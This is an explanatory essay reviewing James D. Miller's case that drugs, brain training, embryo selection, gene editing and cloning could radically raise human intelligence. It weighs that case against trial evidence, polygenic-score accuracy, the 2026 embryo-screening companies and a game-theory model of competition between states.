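# James D. Miller on cognitive enhancement, embryo selection and genetic gains in intelligence

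## Miller's argument and his case for drugs and brain training

James D. Miller is an American economist who argues that radically greater intelligence could come from biology as well as from computers, the better-known route. He writes about cognitive enhancement, meaning any intervention that raises mental ability, whether through drugs, training, implants or genes. He expects some parents and governments to choose or alter the genes of future children, and their rivals to copy them. These smarter people would then speed up science, including efforts to build a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

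Miller teaches at Smith College in Massachusetts. His faculty profile, Smith College's *James Miller*, lists law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology as his fields, and mentions his podcast, Future Strategist. According to a CV he keeps online, he joined Smith in 1996 and wrote a 2004 column titled "Should We Fear 'Cosmetic Neurology'". Cosmetic neurology is the use of brain drugs by healthy people. Miller (2012) discussed enhancement at book length in *Singularity Rising*. Rothman, in *Editor's Blog Review*, placed the book close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the LessWrong forum, two early centres of worry about superintelligence.

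The shortest statement of the argument is a guest post on a blog. There Miller (2014), in *Bracing for an Intelligence Explosion*, defined a singularity as the point in history when enhanced intelligence "radically remakes human civilization". Many writers tie the word to machines alone. Miller's definition leaves open whose intelligence gets enhanced, and he names two main paths: computer chips that keep doubling in speed, and the rapidly falling price of reading DNA. The biological side of his case runs roughly like this:

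1. Biology can raise human intelligence a great deal. Once scientists learn its genetic basis, parents will be able to have brilliant children, and smart drugs, brain training, implants and neurofeedback will add to the effect.
2. Somebody will do it. The economic and military rewards are very large, and no world body is strong enough to prevent it.
3. Others will have to follow. If Chinese eight-year-olds, and only they, regularly mastered calculus, the United States would drop its moral objections.
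4. Smarter minds speed up everything else, AI included. In the post Miller spells this out mainly for computers, which could study their own workings and improve them, but he expects the future to belong to the most intelligent of either kind.

Leah Libresco, who ran the blog, doubted the last step of the argument in a note under the post. She pointed out that clever people often want money, leisure or a quiet life of research, and that a country that bred children enraptured with calculus might find them not very responsive to its wishes. That seems a fair objection to the military version of the argument, but it is much weaker against the scientific version, since people who want only a life of research are the ones who would speed up research.

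Miller's confidence rests partly on the number of paths. Hanson, in *Miller's Singularity Rising*, complained that the book describes several without saying which is likely. Miller replies in the post, in effect, that he doesn't need to, because the paths are many and independent. If *n* independent paths each have a probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The post names six (computers, genetics, drugs, brain training, implants and neurofeedback). If each had a one-in-five chance, a number picked only for illustration, the chance that at least one works would be 74 percent. Without drugs, brain training and neurofeedback, it would be 49 percent. So the non-genetic methods matter to the argument, even though Miller treats them as a supplement to genetics.

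### IQ, heritability and IVF

An IQ test is a set of puzzles, such as vocabulary questions, number series and patterns with a missing piece. Test makers compare each person's result with those of a large sample of the same age, then rescale the results so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. The score therefore shows how a person ranks against others of the same age. About 2.3 percent of people score above 130, and roughly 1 in 740 above 145. A test maker would need to examine some 30,000 people to find one who scores 160 or higher, four standard deviations above average, so there is very little data to support scores beyond that. Miller predicts people as far above Einstein in mathematics as Einstein was above Miller, but no one could check an IQ score assigned to them.

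Researchers disagree somewhat about how much IQ predicts. The economist William Dickens told the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on these ideas, that IQ predicts a person's success better than any other measure, including parents' income, The New Atlantis (2009) reported. But Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007), which pooled studies that followed people over time, found that school grades and parents' social position predicted success nearly as well as IQ. IQ correlated at 0.56 with later education, 0.45 with occupation and 0.23 with income. A correlation of 0.23 means that IQ differences are associated with about 5 percent of the variation in income.

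A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. If a whole population gained 5 points with its spread unchanged, the share above 145 would nearly triple, from 0.14 to 0.38 percent. This is the best reason to take modest enhancement seriously, but it holds only if people who already score high gain too.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Researchers usually estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so a rough estimate is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins at 0.50, the estimate is 0.60. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010), in *The Heritability of General Cognitive Ability Increases Linearly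 from Childhood to Young Adulthood*, found heritability of 41 percent at age nine and 66 percent at seventeen.

The 66 percent heritability figure describes variation within one population under its current conditions. It does not mean that genes supply 66 percent of anybody's intelligence, or that nothing else can change it, and it does not explain why two groups differ. Average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, a set of online reading-group notes on biological enhancement, and that is far too fast for genes to be the cause. The heritability figure gives Miller evidence that useful genetic variation exists, but it does not identify the variants.

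In a fertility clinic, parents can choose from this variation. In IVF (in vitro fertilization), hormones ripen several eggs in one cycle instead of the usual one. A doctor collects them, often ten or more from a younger woman, and the laboratory fertilizes them and grows the embryos for five or six days. Many stop developing. An embryologist can take a few cells from each surviving embryo for DNA testing and freeze the embryos until the results arrive. The embryos differ as brothers and sisters do, because each egg and each sperm carries a random half of a parent's genes. The parents must in any case decide which one to implant.

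### Smart drugs

People have used cognitive enhancers without waiting for proof that they work. Discover (2009) described a University of Maryland study of 1,208 college students in which 18 percent had taken drugs such as Ritalin or Adderall without a prescription, mainly to help them study. In an informal poll by the journal *Nature*, 20 percent of more than 1,400 readers said they had used prescription drugs to sharpen their thinking, about half of them daily or weekly. Milder "smart drug" supplements are more widely used. Al-Rodhan (2019), in *The Runaway Train of Cognitive Enhancement*, reported that 30 percent of Americans had taken them at least once in 2017, although studies repeatedly found a negligible effect on intellect.

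Miller's post linked the words "smart drugs" to TruBrain, a seller of such supplements, but his claim was about "likely advances", not the products available in 2014. That was reasonable, since five years earlier Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, had called purpose-made drugs, gene therapy and neural implants nearly all experimental, unlike education and caffeine.

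Prescription stimulants have now been tested in a decent number of trials. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?*, pooled placebo-controlled experiments on single doses. Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, improved performance by 0.12 of a standard deviation, and methylphenidate, the active ingredient in Ritalin, improved it by 0.21. Amphetamine showed no reliable benefit. On the IQ scale, the two gains would be about 2 and 3 points. That conversion is generous, since the experiments measured abilities such as recall and attention over a few hours, and nobody has shown a lasting rise in general ability.

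The gains also may not reach the people Miller cares about most. In *Not So Smart?*, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo on different days and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that fit under a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and made more moves but chose less valuable sets. Those who did better than average on placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. This is one small experiment, but if stimulants mostly help the tired and the distracted, they do nothing to multiply the number of people with IQs above 145.

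Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter* introduced a wide audience to one explanation, which is based on evolution. The new research it discussed examines why people are not smarter already. If a simple chemical change improved the brain without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have found it, so a drug that sharpens focus is likely to reduce something else, such as flexibility. The argument has gaps, because natural selection favored traits that helped people leave surviving offspring, rather than traits that improved examination results. Food was also scarce when humans evolved and is cheap now, so people today might be able to sustain a brain that burns more energy. The argument still suggests that we should be surprised if a pill produced large gains without drawbacks.

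Enhancement drugs also raise safety concerns. James Swanson, who took part in trials of Adderall and modafinil for attention deficit disorder, objected in Scientific American's *Turbocharging the Brain* to the common comparison between these drugs and glasses.

Creatine, a cheap supplement popular with weightlifters, has attracted some of the more hopeful claims. The reading-group notes in *SRG 4* recorded surprise that Gwern, a well-known independent writer on such experiments, thought it could give ordinary people 3 extra IQ points. In *The Effects of Creatine Supplementation on Cognitive Performance*, Julian-Friedrich Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) gave 123 people creatine for six weeks and a placebo for another six. The results leaned towards a small benefit, perhaps 1 to 2.5 points, but were not statistically significant on either of the main tests.

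### Brain training and neurofeedback

For brain training, Miller linked to Lumosity, a subscription service that offers short computer games. Practice at a memory game is supposed to strengthen memory in general, and with it reasoning and performance at work, an effect known as transfer. Everybody agrees that people get better at the games, but there is disagreement about how much the improvement carries over to other tasks.

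Brain training doesn't seem to improve much beyond the practised tasks. In *Putting Brain Training to the Test*, Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people train online for six weeks. They improved at the tasks they practised but showed no general gain, even on closely related tests. Joseph Kable and colleagues (2017) compared Lumosity with ordinary video games in 128 young adults over ten weeks. Both groups scored higher afterwards, but so did people who took the tests twice without any training. Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016) collected 145 comparisons from trials of working-memory training, the type with the best theoretical case. They found no convincing evidence that it raised intelligence when the control group was also given something to do.

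In January 2016, eighteen months after Miller's post, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, settled a case against Lumosity's maker, Lumos Labs. The commission charged that the company had claimed, without adequate scientific support, that its training improved performance at work and school and protected against dementia. Lumos Labs paid $2 million, and the commission suspended the rest of a $50 million judgment because the company could not afford it. The case was about the company's advertising claims and did not prove that brain training can never work. Together with the trials, though, it leaves little support for including brain training on Miller's list.

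Neurofeedback shows people a live signal of their own brain activity, usually from electrodes on the scalp, so that they can learn to change it. Danaylov (2013), in *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising*, listed it among the enhancements Miller had used. Most of the good trials involve people with attention deficit disorder. Samuel Westwood and colleagues (2025), in *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, reviewed 38 randomized trials and found practically no effect on symptoms when the raters probably did not know who had been treated. They did find a small gain in processing speed. If the method does so little for these patients, it looks unlikely to raise the intelligence of healthy people by much.

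Miller's list leaves out schooling, the non-genetic method with the strongest evidence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, found that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. But rich countries have already achieved much of this gain.

### From IQ points to economic growth

The publisher's description of Miller's book includes a scenario in which drugs designed to fight Alzheimer's disease or keep soldiers alert turn out to raise the IQ of everyone who takes them, adding a percentage point to world economic growth. The world economy grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so growth would rise by about a third. If that continued for forty years, the world would be almost 50 percent richer than it would otherwise have been.

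The medical half of the scenario has not yet come true. Lecanemab, a new Alzheimer's drug that clears the protein amyloid from the brain, slowed patients' decline by 27 percent over eighteen months in its main trial. Its side effects included brain swelling and bleeding. Slowing a disease gives no reason to expect a gain in people who don't have it. Modafinil, which armed forces have used to keep crews awake, mostly restores mental performance lost to lack of sleep.

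Studies of individuals commonly find that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages. At that rate, a drug that gave everybody 3 points would make the world about 3 percent richer, but the gain would happen only once. To add a percentage point to growth every year, the average IQ would have to rise by a point every year, or 40 points in forty years. That is more than three times as fast as scores rose in the twentieth century.

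Comparisons between countries give much larger effects. Garett Jones and W. Joel Schneider (2006), in *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth*, found that each additional point of national average IQ was associated with 0.11 percentage points more growth per year. On that estimate, a worldwide gain of 9 points would be enough for Miller's scenario, and methylphenidate would supply 3 of those points on a very optimistic reading of the trials. A country could benefit more than its individual workers do if able people make their colleagues more productive, save more, cooperate more easily or choose better policies. Such spillovers might account for the gap between the two estimates.

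It might also come from bad data. Jones and Schneider relied on national averages from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), which gave figures for 185 countries but had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Some samples were tiny or plainly unrepresentative. The figure for Equatorial Guinea, for example, came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Average IQ of Sub-Saharan Africans*, by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010), put that average near 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen put it below 70. This difference is larger than the 9-point gain the growth scenario needs. Even 82 is hard to interpret, because a test written for British schoolchildren may not measure the same thing in people with little schooling.

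Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used international school tests in mathematics and science instead of the Lynn and Vanhanen figures, and found similarly that one standard deviation in scores was associated with about 2 percentage points more growth a year. So the correlation doesn't depend on the worst data. The direction of cause remains unsettled, because rich countries have better schools, better food and less disease, all of which raise test scores. In another scenario from the same description of Miller's book, technology reduces the "cognitive cost of living in impoverished environments". If poverty carries such a cost, part of the link between scores and growth runs from wealth to scores, and a pill would not reproduce that part.

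The 1 percent wage figure is the safer guide to what a drug would do, but it could also be misleading. Employers may pay for a high score partly because it sets someone apart from other applicants, and that advantage disappears once everyone takes the same drug. Miller discussed enhancers and signaling in a section of his chapter for Daniel Araya's collection *Augmented Intelligence* (2018).

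## How embryo selection and gene editing would raise intelligence

Miller expects most of the gain to come from genes, and embryo selection is the simplest way to get it. Clinics have used the method since the 1990s to avoid single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis, where a test of one gene shows which embryos are safe. Intelligence is harder to select for because thousands of genetic variants affect it, nearly all of them only slightly.

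Researchers deal with this by building a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many variants. They compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults with those adults' test results, and give each variant a weight that reflects how much better or worse its carriers do. A laboratory can then read an embryo's DNA, add up the weights and compare the total with those of the other embryos. The doctor implants the embryo with the highest total first. The average gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly:

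gain in IQ points ≈ i(n) × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the population. The formula divides by 2 because siblings differ less than strangers do. The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the genetic variance between siblings at half that in the population.

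With ten embryos and a genetic predictor whose R² is 0.33, choosing the embryo with the highest score would raise expected IQ by about 9 points over the average embryo. Half of the predicted variance is between siblings, so the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 6.1 points (√0.165 ≈ 0.41, times 15), and the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With an R² of 0.10, the gain would be about 5 points.

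| R² of the score | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Better genetic scores and more embryos both bring diminishing returns. A score has to explain four times as much variation to double the gain, and once a couple has a hundred embryos, the next one has only about a 1 percent chance of being the best so far.

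In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which amounts to an R² of 0.5. No polygenic score came close to that in 2014, so their estimate describes a mature technology. Even so, they expected selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over fifty years.

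Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* bases its estimates on what geneticists could already measure. Common variants seemed to explain at least a third of the variation in IQ, which capped the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 9 points. The best genetic score available in 2016 would have delivered about 3. But some embryos have abnormal chromosomes, some do not survive freezing, and many fail to implant or miscarry, so couples often end up with their second or fourth choice. Using data from two groups of IVF patients, Gwern estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points. Gwern used the same statistical method as Shulman and Bostrom, and nearly all of the difference between their estimates comes from the accuracy of the score and the number of embryos that survive.

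### A thousand Einsteins a year

Miller had described embryo selection on a far larger scale in a 2007 article, "A Thousand Chinese Einsteins Every Year", which Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor James D. Miller* quotes at length. He had read that two British clinics could safely collect thousands of eggs from one woman. He imagined China testing all its college students and forcing those with intelligence genes in the top 1 in 10,000 to give eggs or sperm. The state would create a billion embryos a year and implant the best 10,000. Miller supposed that one in ten of these would reach its genetic potential, producing 1,000 new Einsteins a year, the first of whom would be adults by 2035.

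He said each chosen embryo would have the potential to rank in the top one-billionth of humanity. He seems to have multiplied the rarity of the parents (1 in 10,000) by that of the embryos (the best 1 in 100,000) to get one in a billion. Multiplying doesn't work here because the embryos are chosen from among the children of exceptional parents. The distances from the average have to be added instead.

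If China knew the effect of every variant, the effects added up, and the totals followed a normal distribution, people in the top 1 in 10,000 would average about 4 standard deviations above the mean in genetic potential, and their children would have the same average. The best 1 in 100,000 draws from a normal distribution average about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, but siblings have only 71 percent of the population's spread (the square root of one half), so selection would add about 3.2. The total is a little over 7, and one in a billion requires only 6, so Miller's shortcut understated the result.

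His guess of one success in ten is also surprisingly close. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, the average child in the program would score about 175, and around 9 percent would score above 190, the one-in-a-billion level.

The billion embryos are the least realistic part of the scenario and also the least important. China had roughly 80 million people of college age, so about 8,000 would qualify, half of them women, and each woman would have to supply 250,000 eggs a year. A girl has only 300,000 to 400,000 eggs left at puberty. But if China chose its 10,000 from ten million embryos instead, selection would still add 2.4 standard deviations, for a total of 6.3. That would take about 2,500 eggs per woman. Miller thought the British clinics could collect roughly that many, but they never did. According to Gwern, standard IVF has largely reached its limit, and stimulating the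 ovaries to release more eggs at once is dangerous.

These gains depend on perfect genetic knowledge. With a score that captures a fifth of the genetic variance, the gain from each step would shrink by more than half, because it is proportional to the square root of that share, and the square root of 0.2 is 0.45. The parents would average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and selection would add 1.4, for a total of about 3. Fewer than ten of the 10,000 embryos would reach the one-in-a-billion level. About 12,000 of the 17 million babies born in China in 2017 had, by chance, genes at least as favorable as those of the average chosen embryo.

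The calculation also holds only if genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range observed in people. Animal breeding gives some support for this. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens of 1957 and 2005 breeds on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much. But breeders needed decades to achieve that, and they could discard birds with weak legs or failing hearts along the way.

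### Removing mutations, editing genes and cloning

In January 2014 Miller proposed a route that seemed to need no polygenic score. It relied on reducing mutational load, a person's total burden of harmful mutations. Miller argued in his guest post later that year that because natural selection keeps such mutations rare, a variant that almost nobody else has is much more likely to do harm than good. A clinic that could edit embryos might therefore replace every very rare variant with the common version without knowing what each variant does. In the article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Spell-checking the genome to remove burden of bad genetic mutations*, he wrote that radical enhancement "might become child's play" if mutational load turned out to explain much of why people differ in intelligence.

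The idea was already circulating. In *Do you have an overall view on the feasibility and timeline*, a LessWrong question session with Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, whom Miller quoted in his article, one suggestion was to error-correct the genome or, failing that, to dig up the mathematician Gauss and clone him.

Miller's article cited Shulman and Bostrom for a gain of about 10 points from choosing one embryo in ten. When he shared the article on LessWrong, a reader objected that this estimate was for a different method. Shulman and Bostrom's calculation assumes that scientists know how particular genes affect IQ, while Miller's proposal was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge. Miller answered that his sentence included the qualification "(not just for minimizing mutational load)", and that he would have preferred an estimate for load alone but didn't have one. The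 reader replied that zero would be a better estimate than the one he had used. Zero seems too low, but the objection was right, because the article gave no evidence about how much its own method would raise IQ.

More recently, Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues (2023) searched the protein-coding DNA of several hundred thousand British volunteers and found eight genes in which rare damaging variants are associated with clearly lower cognitive performance. So Miller was right that such variants exist and matter. But few people carry them, and repairing one would move its carrier back towards the average, not produce a genius. Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues (2025) used whole-genome data to estimate how much rare and common variants contribute to the heritability of 34 traits. On average, rare variants accounted for about a fifth of heritability and common variants for about two thirds. Mutational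 load therefore contributes, but much less than Miller's argument needed.

Removing the load would also take many edits. Brenna Henn and colleagues (2016) estimated that one person carries 12,000 or more harmful variants, most of them very mild. Miller returned to gene editing in *Genetically enhancing our children could raise interest rates* (Business Insider India, 2016), where he wrote that CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA at a chosen place, would let clinics add helpful variants that neither parent has. Selection can't do that because it only picks among the combinations that the parents happen to produce.

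Gene editing has to change the variants that actually affect intelligence. Embryo selection can use a polygenic score based on variants that merely sit near them, because neighboring stretches of DNA usually pass to a child together, but editing those nearby variants would have no effect. Each correct edit would also add very little. If 10,000 equally important common variants produced half of the variation in IQ, changing one copy of one of them would raise IQ by about 0.15 points, and a 15-point gain would take a hundred edits with no mistakes.

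Current practice is a long way from that. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a liver disorder by altering two DNA base pairs, Mother Jones (2026) reported, and the change affected only liver cells. An edit to an embryo reaches every cell and passes to later generations. Michael Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) used CRISPR to cut a single gene in human embryos and found that about half of the cuts went unrepaired, and that the embryo often lost part or all of a chromosome as a result. Newer editors avoid cutting through both strands, but nobody has shown that they can safely make a hundred changes in an embryo. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". He has a commercial interest in selection,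 but the laboratory evidence supports his view.

The law is another obstacle. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia and China all prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, according to Mother Jones, and China imprisoned the biophysicist He Jiankui for doing so in 2018. Two new companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, say they will edit embryos only to prevent disease. Bootstrap Bio, whose founders openly wanted to raise intelligence, ran out of money.

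Cloning does not require knowing which genes affect intelligence. A technician replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell of the person to be copied, and the child is in effect that person's identical twin, born later. Miller, an economist at Smith College, made a case for cloning the mathematician John von Neumann and Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, at the end of an interview with Razib Khan about how *Singularity Rising* had held up. The LessWrong post *Modest Superintelligences* describes a plan to produce 100,000 people of von Neumann's ability.

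A clone would probably fall short of the original, because a person chosen for extreme ability usually benefited from luck and upbringing as well as genes. If von Neumann had an IQ of 190, a figure used purely for illustration, and heritability were the 66 percent that Haworth and colleagues found at age seventeen, the average clone would score about 100 + 0.66 × 90, or 159. About two dozen of 100,000 clones would match him. A group averaging 159 would still be extraordinary, and no form of selection available today comes close to producing one.

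The biology is less encouraging. Zhen Liu and colleagues (2018) produced the first monkeys cloned by this method, two healthy animals from 79 transferred embryos, using cells from a fetus. When they used cells from adult monkeys, 181 transferred embryos produced two babies, and both died soon after birth. Von Neumann died in 1957, so there is no living cell to start from. Someone would have to read his DNA from remains and rebuild it chemically. Gwern estimated that this would cost about a billion dollars for a whole genome and thought it unlikely for decades.

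### What clinics could offer by 2026

Business Insider India published Miller's most testable claim in June 2016. He reported that Khan and Stephen Hsu, a physicist who studies genetics, had told him on his podcast that fertility clinics might well be able to raise the expected intelligence of clients' children significantly within five to ten years. That put the deadline between June 2021 and June 2026. Hsu helped bring about the predicted change as a co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction.

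The scores have improved a great deal since then. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated an average gain of 2.5 points from five embryos, which corresponds to a score that explains about 4 percent of the variation (R² of about 0.04). In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), researchers at Herasight described a score that explained 16.4 percent of the variation in a short reasoning test.

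A figure like 16.4 percent can overstate how useful a score is for choosing between embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 survey of the companies, pointed out that early scores partly picked up variants that are common in families with money or good schools. Such variants can predict who does well in the population without causing any difference between two embryos of the same couple. Researchers can check for this by comparing siblings to see whether the one with the higher score does better. Herasight's researchers did this with 4,642 pairs of British siblings, and the score kept 88 percent of its effect. By the formula, that gives about 5.8 points for the best of ten embryos. The researchers then corrected for the imprecision of the test, which has only 13 questions, and this raised the figure to about 7.4. The correction is standard and probably reasonable, but it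 assumes that a better test would measure the same ability with less noise. Herasight also kept the details of its score secret, so outsiders cannot check the prediction. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included those details.

Nucleus Genomics, the most visible seller, launched its embryo service in June 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that in September 2026 the company presented a new model that explained about 19 percent of the variation among family members. Nucleus gave an expected difference of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who skipped the test wouldn't deliberately choose the lowest, so the better comparison is with an average embryo, over which the projected gain is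 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives. Another company, Orchid, says it doesn't screen for IQ, though it does test for intellectual disability.

Independent scientists dispute how much parents can do with such numbers. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that selecting embryos to get smart children is "pretty impossible" at present. The article also cited the 2.5-point estimate from 2019, which the newer scores would roughly double. Her doubt is stronger for a single family than for the average across families. If a couple has two embryos and uses a score as good as Nucleus's, the higher-scoring embryo will be the smarter child only about 64% of the time. Karavani and colleagues tested this with height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families with grown children. The highest-scoring child was the tallest in only a quarter of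 the families.

The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. It found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ, and recommended that the company change or drop several claims. Nucleus said it would appeal, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December that the company was still offering predictions of intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised against polygenic screening as a clinical service in December 2025. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, wrote that professional bodies called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists were divided.

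Hsu and Khan were about right on timing, since companies were selling the service before the ten years were up. The size of the effect is more debatable. At Nucleus's accuracy, selecting from five embryos, a more typical number than ten, would add 5.4 points, which is close to the highest estimate for an extra year of schooling. If losses during IVF cut the gain as sharply as they did in Gwern's two patient groups, only 1 to 1.6 points would remain. Miller's article asked readers to imagine clinics adding 15 points by 2021 and another 50 within the next ten years. At the accuracy of 2026, even the first 15 points would require selecting from about a thousand embryos. Miller told Khan that biological engineering had advanced less than he had expected.

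The gain would also be smaller for people of non-European ancestry. Companies build their scores mainly from people of European descent, and the patterns that link a marker to the variant that affects intelligence differ between populations. Herasight's score kept 66 percent of its effect in African American children and 59 percent in East Asian American children, though the second figure rests on only 136 children. This is a problem for the 2007 scenario, because China could not simply use a score built in Britain. It would need DNA and test results from a very large number of its own citizens.

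Many variants affect more than one trait, and critics worry that parents who select for intelligence will also get something they don't want, such as a higher risk of autism or anorexia. Herasight's researchers looked at 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favorable links, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and no significant rise in autistic traits. They compared unrelated children, so family background could explain part of this. A more common drawback is that parents also want other things, and selecting for those reduces the gain in IQ. If a couple gives equal weight to IQ and to an unrelated health score, the expected gain in each falls to 71 percent of what it would be if they selected for it alone. Anomaly told Mother Jones that clients should look at serious health risks first and then, if they care about it, at IQ.

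Having few embryos to choose from limits the gain from selection, even with better genetic scores. A score that perfectly captured the effects of all common variants would add about 7 IQ points with five embryos. One proposed solution is to grow eggs in the laboratory from skin or blood cells. Gwern thought that couples could then have hundreds of embryos and gain one to two standard deviations. Scientists could also turn the best embryos back into eggs and sperm and repeat the selection over several generations in the laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five such rounds would add up to 65 points, the only selection figure on the scale of Miller's predictions. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 human eggs from skin cells. About 9 percent of them grew into early embryos after fertilization, all with abnormal chromosomes.

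## Competition between parents and between countries

Miller expects enhancement to spread without anyone planning it. He wrote in Business Insider India that once a few parents anywhere use embryo selection or gene editing to have smarter children, many others will feel obliged to follow, because IQ affects how people's lives turn out so much. Rich parents already pay tens of thousands of dollars for private elementary schools that improve a child's prospects slightly. He expected them to pay a fertility clinic no more than that for a much larger effect.

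Miller thought politics would then spread the practice to everyone else. Once the technology was shown to work, liberals would demand subsidies so that poor children could keep up with rich ones. American conservatives would agree, for fear of falling behind countries that raised their children's IQ. Miller's example was a China whose workers, scientists and soldiers had a 30-point IQ advantage, so that the average Chinese person outscored about 98 percent of Americans. He thought America could then hope, at best, for something like Hong Kong's international status. He didn't explain the comparison, but Hong Kong is a rich city whose defense and foreign policy are controlled by another government.

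Many parents seem willing in principle. Harvard research described in Genetic Literacy Project's *The future creeps closer* (2024) found that about two thirds of Americans would want a clinic to help them choose an embryo by its genes, and that nearly a third would consider going through IVF just for that. The article presented the option as a way to lower the risk of diseases such as diabetes and cancer, so the figures may overstate interest in IQ screening. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argued that the companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Some of what these parents would be buying is rank, such as a place at a selective university, and if everybody bought it, they would all pay but their children's ranks would stay the same.

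Miller's political forecast has not come true so far. After news broke in 2024 that a company was offering to screen embryos for IQ, UnHerd (2024) described alarm on both left and right, and the British campaign group Hope Not Hate warned of "a new age of eugenics". But Miller said the demand for subsidies would come only after the technology had proved itself, so this reaction is only weak evidence against his forecast.

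### A game between two states

Miller teaches game theory, but he made his argument about countries in words. What follows is a reconstruction. Two rival states each choose whether to enhance their next generation or abstain. B is the benefit a state gets from smarter citizens whatever its rival does, and C is the cost, including the moral objections of its people. A is the extra advantage of being the only state to enhance, and L is the loss from being the only one that doesn't. One state's payoffs are then:

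| | Rival abstains | Rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Enhance** | B + A − C | B − C |
| **Abstain** | 0 | −L |

A state does better by enhancing if B + A > C when its rival abstains, and if B + L > C when its rival enhances. Suppose B is 2, C is 5, and A and L are both 4. A state gains 1 by enhancing alone, loses 3 if both enhance, and loses 4 if it alone abstains. Both states therefore enhance and lose 3 each, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A is only 2, a state that enhances alone loses 1, so neither wants to start, but each would still follow the other. If B is larger than C, a state will enhance even without a rival.

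The Hong Kong comparison and the example of Chinese eight-year-olds who master calculus both describe a country left behind, so they support B + L > C but don't explain why any country would start. To explain that, Miller relies on differences between countries. He argued that even if the United States rejected eugenics for moral reasons, some other countries would not, and no world body is strong enough to stop them. In terms of the game, one state with a low C is enough to begin, and a large L then leads the rest to follow.

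L is probably not large at present. Stephen Hsu told Hanania, in *The Future of Humanity Is IVF Babies and Chinese Domination*, that IVF accounts for 3 to 5 percent of births in most developed countries and about 10 percent in Denmark, where the public health system pays for it. Suppose a country reached the Danish level and every IVF couple gained 5.4 points, roughly what they could expect from using the best scores of 2026 to choose among five embryos. The average IQ of that year's children would rise by about half a point, and the share above 145 would rise by about a fifth. A government might well want that, but it would not reduce a rival to Hong Kong's position.

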